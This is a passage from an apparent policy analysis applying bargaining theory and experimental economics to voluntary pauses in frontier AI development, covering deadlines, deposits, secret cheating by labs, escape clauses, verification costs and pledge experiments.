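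The result changes if the talks might end suddenly. Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina (2007) considered negotiations in which a government could impose a deadline at any time. If, in the example, a rejected opening offer has a 25 per cent chance of ending the talks with no deal, B expects 60 from rejecting an offer of 60, so it is willing to accept. A keeps 40, which is more than the 37.5 it expects from waiting, so they agree in the opening round. If the risk is only 20 per cent, A would have to offer about 67 and again prefers to wait. An uncertain end date can therefore produce earlier agreement than a fixed one, but only if the risk is large enough to deter both sides from waiting.

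Negotiators who wait until the end risk missing the deadline if their offers take time to arrive. *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control* (Ma and Manove, 1993) models this with random delays, so players do not fully control when their offers are made. The players hold back early on, then make and reject offers, and usually agree late, but sometimes they miss the deadline. For a frontier lab, the delay might come from a legal review or a board meeting. Later sections cover evidence from experiments and labour disputes on how real negotiators behave as time runs out.

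### Deadlines that can be moved

A signing deadline of 31 March has little force if the labs can extend it. A three-lab pause is worth 6 units to each lab on 1 April, just as it was the day before, so if C is holding out for better terms, it can expect A and B to keep talking. C therefore has no reason to give way on the last day.

A deadline is credible only if the negotiators cannot extend it or would lose something by extending it. Schelling gave the example of American officials whose negotiating position is fixed by a law that Congress will not meet in time to change. A foundation could set such a deadline for a pause pledge by offering to pay labs that sign by 31 March, since the labs could not extend the offer themselves. A lab's next training run could also act as a deadline if the lab has already paid for nonrefundable computing time. But if such a deadline passes without agreement,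 the labs may lose a pause they would have agreed to soon afterwards.

It also matters who controls the deadline. Ozyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, found that when one side can credibly threaten to walk away for good, the negotiation leads to a single, efficient deal, though this option also shifts bargaining power. *Bargaining with Endogenous Deadlines* reports that when the parties choose the deadline themselves, along with how much of the prize disappears after it, the outcome is still unique but may be wasteful, and always is if the players are very patient. This favours letting an outside sponsor set the date for a pause pledge, provided the labs believe the sponsor will stick to it.

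### What a lab should lose by cheating

Once a pause has begun, a known expiry date can also remove a reason to comply in the final month. Suppose the payoffs in the three-lab table are for one month and everyone knows that June is the last month of the pause. In earlier months, A might hold back from cheating because B and C would stop cooperating if they found out. In June, A has no future cooperation to lose, and it gets 6 by pausing and 8 by secretly continuing.

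If A also loses more than 2 units for cheating, it gets less than 6 and does better by pausing. This threshold is the same however many of the others pause, because A gains 2 units by continuing in every row of the table. If inspectors might miss the cheating, the penalty must be larger, exceeding 4 units with a 50 per cent chance of detection and 20 with a 10 per cent chance. A deposit would also have to stay locked up until the inspectors had finished checking June's records.

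The penalty should lapse if another signatory breaks the pledge. Otherwise, a lab that finds its rivals training again would have to choose between pausing alone, with a payoff of −2, and resuming training, which would incur a penalty of more than 2.

Labs could create this cost in several ways.

| Device | What a lab loses by breaking its pledge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | A sum fixed in advance | The lab keeps it if nobody detects the cheating |
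| Public statement | Reputation with staff, customers and governments | Vague wording lets the lab deny a breach |
| Third-party custody of chips or model files | Time, and the chance to restart in secret | The lab may have other chips or copies |
| Notice period | Its head start over the others | A lab that cheats gives no notice |
| Reassigning staff or computing power | The cost of getting them back | The cost falls as leases and contracts run out |

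A deposit is the easiest to set at the right size, since the labs can choose a sum worth more than 2 units to each of them. They must also decide who receives the money if a lab cheats. Paying it to the other signatories would compensate them but give them a reason to make false accusations. Paying it to a charity avoids this. Schelling's warning about the house buyer's bet applies here, because a third party that holds the deposit might agree to give it back. He suggested making bets with many people, so that it would be too expensive to negotiate with them all. Whether a court would enforce the forfeit is a separate legal question.

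A public statement is easy to make, so its value as a commitment depends on how much a lab would suffer for breaking it. Schelling noted that people can stake their reputation only if both the original position and the final outcome become known, so a lab that trains in secret also escapes this penalty. He also observed that negotiators look for an excuse that makes a retreat seem consistent with what they said before. A lab that promises to stop "dangerous" training can later claim that its training isn't dangerous, an excuse it would not have if it had named a limit on computing power.

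Custody and reassignment depend less on detection. If an outside organisation holds the passwords to a lab's largest computing cluster, the lab has to ask for them before using it again, and the other parties will hear about the request. If the lab has leased the cluster to universities for a year, it has to buy out the leases whether or not anyone is watching. Schelling similarly argued that two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to destroy the island's usefulness to make the agreement believable. The equivalent for AI would be expensive and partial, since a lab that leases out half its computing power can still train models on the rest.

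A large penalty for withdrawing can deter a lab from signing. Suppose A thinks there is a chance r that a company outside the agreement will overtake it, raising its cost of pausing from 6 to 20. A joint pause would then give A 12 − 20 = −8. If A can leave openly without penalty, signing is worth 6 × (1 − r) to it, which is positive as long as r is less than 1. If the penalty for leaving is 9, A will stay and accept the −8, so signing is worth 6 − 14r, and A would refuse to sign once r is above about 43 per cent. The labs can avoid this by penalising only secret cheating and allowing withdrawal without penalty, with notice, on grounds that the pledge sets out in advance.

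## Models of how long a pause holds once it has begun

If labs B and C catch lab A training in secret and restart their own work, A loses the rest of the pause as well as any deposit. Whether that prospect deters A depends on how long it can cheat before the others find out and how much it cares about the months that follow.

### When losing the pause is penalty enough

Suppose the payoffs in the three-lab example are for one month, and the labs face the same choice every month. While all three pause, each gets 6 a month. If A resumes in secret, it gets 8 a month for L months, until B and C find out. B and C then restart, and all three labs get 0 a month after that.

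To compare the two, A needs a discount factor d, the weight it gives next month's payoff relative to this month's. With d = 0.9, a unit next month is worth 0.9 units now, and a unit the month after is worth 0.81. Keeping the pledge is worth 6 + 6d + 6d² + … = 6/(1 − d), and cheating is worth 8(1 − d^L)/(1 − d). Keeping the pledge is at least as good if 6 ≥ 8(1 − d^L), which simplifies to d^L ≥ 0.25.

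| Months before the others find out (L) | Lowest d at which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 0.94 |

Besides impatience, the discount factor reflects the chance that the pause will collapse for an unrelated reason, such as a change of government. If that chance is 10 per cent each month, A should multiply its weight on the next month by 0.9. A lab with a discount factor of 0.8 would comply if inspectors took six months to detect cheating, but not if they took seven.

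Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived a similar condition for two states and found that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce, because the side with the worse deal has more reason to cheat. Suppose the pause requires A to idle more of its chips than the others, so that it loses 9 units a month by pausing instead of 6. A now gets 3 by pausing and still gets 8 by cheating, so the condition becomes d^L ≥ 0.625. If detection takes four months, A's discount factor must be at least 0.89, up from 0.71. A lab that negotiates better terms for itself may therefore get a pause that its rivals are more likely to break.

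The condition also assumes that B and C will restart once they catch A, even though they would gain more by continuing to pause without it. If A expects them to keep pausing, it can expect 8 units every month and will cheat however patient it is. B and C could instead restart briefly and then return to the pause, which would lose them less than restarting for good. Cheating for four months gains A 8 units more than pausing would, but A would lose 12 units in a two-month restart, which is enough to deter a lab that gives every month equal weight.

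A lab's patience affects only whether it cheats secretly. If the others resume at once, a lab that leaves openly loses A units from the first month, so even an impatient lab stays unless its loss from pausing rises above 12.

### Pauses with a known end

When a pause has a fixed expiry date, the temptation to cheat in the last month also spreads to earlier months, which game theorists call unravelling. Suppose June is the last month and no other penalty applies. Everyone expects cheating in June, so A has nothing to lose by cheating in May either. The same reasoning applies to April and every earlier month.

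The problem of a known end date arises only if every lab knows which month is the last and knows that the others know it too. Fearon gave the problem little weight for this reason, noting that it can disappear if the parties are not all sure of the final date. When the end is uncertain, there is always some chance of another month of pause that cheating would put at risk. If the labs are otherwise patient and detection takes one month, a one in four chance that the pause will continue is enough to meet the condition above.

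The sample pledge expires after twelve months unless the signatories renew it, and even a small chance of renewal can deter cheating. If the labs give every month equal weight, detection takes one month, and nobody renews a pause with a lab that has cheated, then A gains 2 units by cheating in the last month but gives up its chance of another year worth 72. When the chance of renewal is the same every year, about 3 per cent is enough to deter A. If detection takes four months, A can gain 8 units by cheating from the ninth month onwards, and the chance of renewal must be at least 10 per cent. But if the labs know that they will renew only once, the second year has a known end and the pause unravels again.

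### Longer pauses and harder bargaining

Labs that expect a pause to last have more reason to keep to it, but also more reason to fight over its terms. This was Fearon's main argument. In his model, two states each prefer a different one of two versions of an agreement. Both hold out until one gives in, and both are worse off in the meantime because they have no agreement. They begin to cooperate only after that, and each then faces the usual temptation to cheat.

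States that care more about the future find an agreement easier to enforce. But they also gain more from holding out for better terms, because they put more value on the later years under those terms and mind a delay less. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 6 units a year more than no deal, and the worse deal 5 more. If both states discount the future by 10 per cent a year, then in the slowest equilibrium they wait a year on average, and reach agreement within a year about 63 per cent of the time. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, his formula gives an average wait of two years.

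By the same logic, when cooperation can last only for a fixed time, the parties agree sooner if that time is shorter. Labs might therefore sign a six-month pause sooner than an open-ended one that fixed each lab's share of computing power for years. Making the short pause renewable would not speed agreement if labs expected to renew it on the same terms. If they could revise the terms at each renewal, they would have less to fight over at the start but would have to bargain again each time.

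Fearon found some support for his argument in US–Soviet arms control. The two sides did little serious negotiating in the 1950s, when neither could reliably check on the other. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty covered atmospheric tests, which each country could detect for itself. Once satellites made it possible to count missile sites, the main obstacle to the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) was deciding which weapons to count and how many each side could keep. Fearon warned that states seldom negotiate seriously over agreements they don't expect to be able to enforce, so a study of serious negotiations will make cheating look like a smaller problem than it is.

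His result is less certain when the parties can compromise. In standard models where each side knows what the other wants, the parties agree at once, however patient they are. When they are unsure, the theory allows both quick agreement and long delay. Having more than two parties can also speed up agreement, because a party that holds out risks being left behind if the others go ahead. C faces this risk if the pledge needs only two signatures, but not if it needs all three.

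### Paying to suspend a pledge

Trade agreements often let a government temporarily suspend a promise without leaving the agreement, though it must usually give something up in return. Rosendorff and Milner asked when such an escape clause makes an agreement more durable in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In their model, two governments repeatedly decide whether to keep trade barriers low. Pressure from domestic firms rises and falls unpredictably, so a government that is usually willing to cooperate may occasionally gain a great deal by breaking its promise.

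Labs could face the same problem. Suppose A's discount factor is 0.5 and detection takes one month, so the pause from next month on is worth 6 units to A today. Then a company outside the agreement releases a strong new model, and for one month the amount A gives up by pausing rises from 6 units to 15. The table shows A's total payoff in an ordinary month and in this one, including the 6 units from later months if the pause continues.

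| What A does this month | Ordinary month | Bad month |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 12 | 3 |
| Cheats, which ends the pause | 8 | 8 |
| Suspends its pledge for a fee of 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Suspends its pledge for a fee of 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Suspends its pledge for a fee of 7 | 7 | 7 |

Without an escape clause, A cheats in the bad month and the pause ends. If the fee is 5, A pays it in the bad month, returns to the pause afterwards, and never uses the clause in an ordinary month. A fee of 7 is too high, because A would rather cheat than pay it. A fee of 1 is too low, because A, B and C would all suspend their pledges every month. In this example, the fee has to be between 2 and 6.

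Rosendorff and Milner proved more generally that some fee always leaves both governments at least as well off as they would be without the clause. Cooperation can survive even between impatient governments if the fee is low enough, but Rosendorff and Milner counted a paid suspension as cooperation, and a low fee means more suspensions. Nobody has to force a government to pay, since refusing would end the agreement. An outside body only has to confirm the payment and tell the other governments.

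They also replied to Fearon, arguing that a government has less reason to fight over the original terms if it can suspend its obligations when they become too burdensome. Their evidence came mostly from trade and was only suggestive. The United States opened 92 cases under its main safeguard law between 1975 and 1990, while firms filed 77 petitions under its antidumping rules, which are generally easier to use, between 1994 and 1999. The higher yearly rate of antidumping petitions fits their claim that governments use easier clauses more often, but the two periods do not overlap.

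Escape clauses are harder to apply to AI than to trade because suspending a pause has lasting effects. A government can remove a tariff after a year, but a lab that trains a better model during a one-month suspension of the pause still has the model when the month is over. The fee for using the clause would have to reflect that advantage, or the clause could allow only steps that a lab can reverse, such as using idle chips to serve more customers.

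### Why growing computing power makes a pause harder to keep

Lasting advantages also weaken the earlier compliance condition, which assumes that A falls back to 0 as soon as the others catch it. Fearon noted a similar problem in civil wars, where a faction that breaks a deal and seizes power may leave its opponents too weak to retaliate. Compliance then depends on whether the others can respond before the cheater's lead becomes decisive.

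*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how that response time changes during a pause. In its model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI models for 36 months but continue safety research. Before the pause, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader's progress (diffusion). Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so its effect shrinks as the follower catches up.

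In a simplified version with a gap of 100 units, the follower at first closes 16.7 units a month, 3.4 from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. It takes 12 months to catch a stationary leader, rather than the six implied by that initial rate, because diffusion slows as the gap narrows. When half the gap remains, diffusion adds only 6.6 units a month, and near the end the follower relies almost entirely on its own research. Gan's formula for the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (here 0.133) and u is the initial ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research (here 3.9).

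During the pause, neither country's models improve, but both countries keep adding chips. In the main example, computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only once a year. A follower that starts to cheat after 24 months therefore has four times its initial research capacity and can catch the leader in 5.7 months instead of 12. The leader is as far ahead as it was on the first day but has less than half as long to respond.

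Inspections that are good enough at the start of a pause can become useless later. If inspectors take ten months to uncover a secret programme, the leader can still respond in time to one that began on the first day. But if the follower starts its programme a year into the pause, it will overtake the leader in 8.6 months, before the inspectors find the programme.

To work out whether the countries would keep to the agreement, Gan assigned payoffs to each outcome that combine the value of survival, the value of strategic control and the cost of development. Each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause and 1.0 from a race. If either country advances in secret and its rival fails to respond, the one that advances gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the secret programme in time, the rival restarts its own and both get the race payoff of 1.0.

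A country that cheats therefore gives up a payoff of 2.5 for a chance at 3.2, and gets 1.0 if it is caught in time. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once inspectors have a 32 per cent chance of discovering it in time. As the catch-up time falls, inspectors have to work faster to maintain that chance, which costs more. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because that is all it gains from pausing instead of racing.

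| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring cost per country | Payoff from pausing after this cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Before then, a joint pause is possible but not certain, because racing is an equilibrium throughout.

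A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. A government that wanted a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheating rival would have to give up 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from pausing.

### How far the 18.9 months can move

Gan recalculated the last month in which the pause can hold under different assumptions.

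| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Inspectors verify that the follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower keeps up through its own research alone | Never holds |
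| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race, up from 50 | 10.8 |
| The countries are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal and a six-month lead is decisive | Never holds |

Matched safety research helps because it makes a joint pause more valuable. In Gan's simulations, with a 36-month pause, it reduced the chance of global catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, a cut of about a third. Gan then applied the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk assumed in the payoff calculations, which raised the payoff of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. This made cheating less tempting and both countries willing to pay more for monitoring.

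Halving the monitoring cost extends the limit to 31.8 months even without matched safety research. The calculation stops applying at that point because too little of the 36-month pause is left for the follower to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. The agreement doesn't break down there.

The direction of these changes is more reliable than the dates. Gan acknowledged choosing the values for survival and strategic control without evidence to guide them, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The main example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the limit falls from 18.9 to 12.4 months.

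A more basic assumption is that the follower wins a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. Cheating benefits the follower only if it can exploit its temporary lead before then. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat, and the limit of 18.9 months no longer follows.

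A more dangerous race can make a pause harder to sustain. The payoffs are based on a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe from a race, but in the scenario behind the catch-up calculations the risk is 80 per cent at the start of the pause. At that level, a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, so inspections don't deter the follower from cheating. Safety research gradually makes restarting less dangerous, and the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from pausing that they stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

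All these limits are much shorter than the five-year pause the AI Futures Project has proposed, but they assume that both countries keep adding chips. If the agreement also froze each country's computing power, and inspectors could verify this, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months. Cheaper monitoring or a faster restart would also help, though neither would stop the catch-up time from falling.

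### When a country would stop without being made to

A pause needs less policing if the parties are no longer tempted to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not been peer reviewed, asked how severe a catastrophe would have to be to remove that temptation. In their model, two countries each choose once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost all economically relevant work.

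A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Both countries lose C if a superintelligence is uncontrolled. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but winning this way carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a country wins after pausing, there is no risk. The chance of winning also depends on which country is ahead and on how uncertain the outcome is.

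For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty, their formulas give the following results.

| Cost of a catastrophe (a safe win is worth 1) | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause, whatever each expects of the other |

The middle range, between the two thresholds, is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if the other does, so a conditional pledge is most useful there. More uncertainty about who would win makes a pause easier to reach. Raising Roussel and colleagues' uncertainty parameter from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

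If one country is far ahead, the two may prefer different choices. Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both paused or both raced. It then prefers to pause, whatever its rival does, once the harm from a catastrophe about equals the value of a safe win. The follower keeps racing until the harm reaches 3.7 times that value. Between those thresholds, the leader pauses alone and the follower tries to overtake it. This resembles Gan's more dangerous scenario, in which the leader would not restart even after discovering that the follower had cheated.

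Roussel and colleagues argued that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This is evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show how governments weigh a catastrophe against losing the race, and their choices in the model depend on that comparison. The 15 per cent risk is also an assumption, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

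The model's weakest assumption is that a country can pause and still win. When both countries pause in the model, one of them still reaches superintelligence, without any risk. A joint pause between equal countries is therefore worth 0.5 to each, since each has a 50% chance of a safe win. Nobody would win during a real moratorium. If each country valued that at 0.25 and the rest of the model stayed the same, a catastrophe would have to be 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, rather than 1.6 times, before a joint pause could hold. If they thought a moratorium was no better than losing the race safely, the figure would be 5.7.

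## Laboratory experiments on conditional giving, broken promises and deadlines

The models so far assume that each party makes the choice that benefits it most. Economists test this by having people play similar games for real money, and many players choose options that earn them less. Most participants are university students who decide alone and anonymously over small sums, whereas a frontier lab's executives answer to investors and know who their rivals are. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which features of a pledge change behaviour than about how often a lab would keep one.

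### Matching what others give

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured how much people will give to a common project once they know what others have given. The 44 players were Zurich undergraduates from subjects other than economics, in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens to keep or put into the project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token it received. Each token given therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.4 to the giver. If all four gave everything, each ended with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gave anything. A player who kept everything while the other three gave everything ended with 44.

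Each student first chose a single contribution. They then filled in a table with the amount they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die roll picked one student in each group, and the experimenters used that student's table to set their contribution according to the average of the other three students' single contributions. The table was in effect a set of binding promises of the form "I will if you will". Each group played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

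A player who cared only about money would enter 0 in every row, and 13 of the 44 students did so. Half of the students (22) gave more when the others gave more. Another six matched the others fairly closely up to about 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more. The remaining three followed none of these patterns.

Half of the students would thus reciprocate at their own expense, which the three-lab example doesn't allow for. But if three students were picked at random from the whole group, the chance that none of them was a complete free rider would be only about one in three.

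The students who reciprocated tended to give slightly less than the other members of their group. Only four matched the others exactly, and in the 22 tables 12 per cent of the entries were above the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues suggested that this shortfall and the free riders together explain why contributions usually fall when a group plays the game repeatedly. The arithmetic below uses invented groups of four. Everyone except the free rider starts by giving 10 tokens, then responds to the average the other three gave in the previous round.

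| Round | Four players who match exactly | Four who give 90% of the others' average | Three who give 90%, with one free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

The figures show what each player gives, excluding the free rider. Even when nobody free rides, a small shortfall wipes out most of the cooperation in ten rounds, and a single free rider makes it fall faster.

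Fischbacher and colleagues called their explanation tentative because their own students played only once. Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, cited evidence for a rival account, in which players' errors explain the decline.

If the shortfall is the cause, a slowdown in which each lab promises to hold back roughly as much as the others may also erode. Each lab would probably slightly overestimate its own restraint, and the overall pace of development would gradually increase. A pledge that sets the same fixed limit for everyone leaves less room for this. The Zurich experiment cannot show whether companies would reciprocate in the first place, because its student participants, unlike companies, did not have to justify their choices to shareholders.

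### Promises that people can drop

The Zurich tables were binding, but Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021), in *The Pledging Puzzle*, studied promises that people could break freely. They asked participants at the University of California, San Diego, to give $5 to GiveDirectly, a charity that makes cash grants to poor households in Kenya and other African countries. The experiment had two sessions a week apart, and 472 people completed both.

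One group could give immediately or refuse. A second could pledge to give the following week or refuse. A third could give immediately, pledge or refuse. The pledge stated that the researchers should ask again the next week, when the person would make a final decision, so everyone knew that the pledge was revocable. These are the results for people who received no further message between the sessions.

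| | Give now or refuse | Pledge or refuse | Give now, pledge or refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave or pledged in the first week | 30.9% | 65.5% | 69.5% |
| Share of pledgers who then refused | – | 46.9% | 70.8% |
| Gave in the end | 30.9% | 34.8% | 35.4% |

The option to pledge more than doubled the number of people who said yes, but the share who eventually gave rose by only about four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Revocable pledges did not reduce giving either. Their main effect was to make the first week's response a poor guide to the second week's. This is a reason not to read much into the number of labs that sign a pledge they can leave at will.

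The people who pledged in the third group had turned down the chance to give immediately, and seven in ten of them later refused to give. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia argue that keen donors gave at once, while many pledgers were putting off an awkward refusal. By analogy, a lab that offers to pause later but declines a smaller step it could take today deserves some suspicion. The lab may have a better excuse than the pledgers, though, since a lab that acts alone falls behind its rivals.

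Andreoni and Serra-Garcia also sent thank-you emails to some of the pledgers, chosen at random, on the day they pledged. In the third group, the email cut the share who later refused from 70.8 to 47.9 per cent, a result of borderline statistical significance. Final giving was about 15 percentage points higher than among people who could only give immediately. Pledgers who received the email also reported feeling more pressure to donate. The email made little difference in the second group, where keen donors had to pledge as well.

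Prompt acknowledgement of a pledge may therefore make it harder for people who are wavering to back out. It is unclear whether it would do the same for a company over months, with billions of dollars at stake. The experiment also left out reciprocity, because no donor's pledge depended on anyone else's and no donor fell behind a rival by keeping a pledge.

Stronger commitments might deter some people. In separate experiments with real donations, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia found that some givers wanted flexibility rather than commitment.

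### When nobody knows where the danger lies

Even non-binding promises can be reliable if breaking one would cause a disaster that also harms the person who broke it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg to play a game in groups of ten, without telling them that it was about climate change.

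Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. In the basic version, each player lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Players first made nonbinding proposals for a group target and nonbinding pledges of how many chips they would buy. They then all bought their chips at the same time. Unlike an assurance contract, the game gave no refunds if the group fell short.

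In a second version, the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. In a third, the loss was €15 but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In the fourth, both the loss and the threshold were uncertain. Ten groups played each version.

| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 |
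| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 |

When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. When they didn't, all 20 groups suffered it. Sixteen of those had bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four had at least an 80 per cent chance of it.

The payoffs explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each, making 135. The tenth player can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer pays €1 for the chip and gets back €0.15 from the lower risk, plus the usual €0.05. The chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so each would like the others to buy it but does better by not buying it, which turns the game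 from a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Knowing the threshold also affected whether players kept their pledges. With a known threshold, 98 per cent of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Two players bought far fewer, and each caused one of the two failures. With an unknown threshold, 82 per cent of players in one version and 75 per cent in the other bought fewer than they had pledged.

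If the threshold for avoiding disaster lies somewhere within a range of w chips, an extra chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer. At €1 each, chips are therefore worth buying only if the range is no wider than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted a dividing line of this kind and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, report that no group avoided disaster when the range was 20 or 30 chips wide, while 40 per cent did when it was 10 wide.

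Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning could help a group that had started out uncertain. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia to play in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common account each round. If the account ended up below the threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

In one set of ten groups, players knew that the threshold was $120. Players in the other groups knew only that it was between $0 and $240, but some learned halfway through that the range was narrower. The table shows how many groups reached $120, which was the middle of every range.

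| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|
| $120 | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 3 of 10 |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | 4 of 10 |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | 7 of 10 |

The more precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. But with so few groups, the difference between three and seven successes could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although this required just $22 from each player.

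These results are relevant to pledges to pause once a danger condition is met. Labs can specify the exact capability level at which the pause starts, but that doesn't establish how close disaster is. If this remains uncertain, each lab may still hope that the others will hold back enough for everyone. An agreed penalty for cheating would then have to discourage this, as a known threshold did in Magdeburg.

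Disagreement about how bad a disaster would be might matter less, since uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm in the experiment. But even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the €6 cost of a player's share of the chips. The game also had no counterpart to an executive who thinks the danger is imaginary, or to winning a race, since a player who kept money back gained no lasting advantage over the others.

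### When the parties grade one another

The Paris climate agreement lets countries set their own targets and then reviews their progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether such reviews lead people to contribute more. Their 195 players, again Magdeburg students, were in groups of five. Each player had 5 cheap chips and 15 expensive ones, so a group had 100. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of that loss fell steadily to zero at 100.

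The groups chose a target, and the players made non-binding pledges. They then contributed in two stages and could see what everyone had given in the first stage before deciding on the second. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another, either after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end. The grades ran from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), a scale used in German schools, and did not affect earnings.

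Players who knew a review was coming pledged somewhat more in all three versions, and they set higher targets, at least when the review came straight after the pledges or at the end. Contributions changed less. The largest increase, 19 per cent, came with the review at the end. This cut the average risk of disaster from 84 to 62 per cent, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in nine. The two earlier reviews had no detectable effect on contributions.

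Barrett and Dannenberg found that the review worked indirectly. Groups with higher targets made higher pledges, and players who saw high pledges expected the others to give more. For each extra chip players expected the others to give on average, they gave about 0.8 more themselves. This is the same conditional cooperation that appeared in Zurich, and it can also lower contributions. The 11 most successful groups had only one free rider in total, defined as someone who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six least successful groups averaged 1.7 free riders each, and the other players in such groups cut their contributions after seeing the low ones.

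The timing of the review also changed what players rewarded. When they graded one another before anyone had contributed, they gave good grades for high pledges. At the midpoint, grades depended only on contributions. At the end, players who had pledged more received worse grades than those who had contributed the same amount after pledging less. An AI agreement whose first assessment is published before inspectors have any records to check would similarly reward labs for ambitious pledges.

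In the final review, players graded themselves more leniently than the rest of the group graded them. Their average grade was 2.4 from themselves and 3.6 from the others, where a lower grade is better. This supports having an outside panel, rather than each lab, decide whether a signatory has complied.

The experiment may underestimate the effect of review, because a grade from four anonymous students is a mild sanction, whereas a lab that publicly broke its word could lose staff, customers and political support. But the experiment also made review easier than it would be for labs. Every player could see, for free, exactly what the others had contributed, while labs would have to rely on inspectors. Barrett and Dannenberg added that countries express their climate pledges in different units, which makes it hard to tell whether similar countries are making similar sacrifices. Labs would have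 the same trouble comparing a 60-day wait with a cap on computing power.

### Short deadlines and failed talks

Bargaining experiments have repeatedly found that people settle close to the deadline. This pattern varies less with the details of the bargaining than other results do. It fits models in which negotiators hold back serious offers until the end, but it doesn't show whether a tighter deadline helps or harms.

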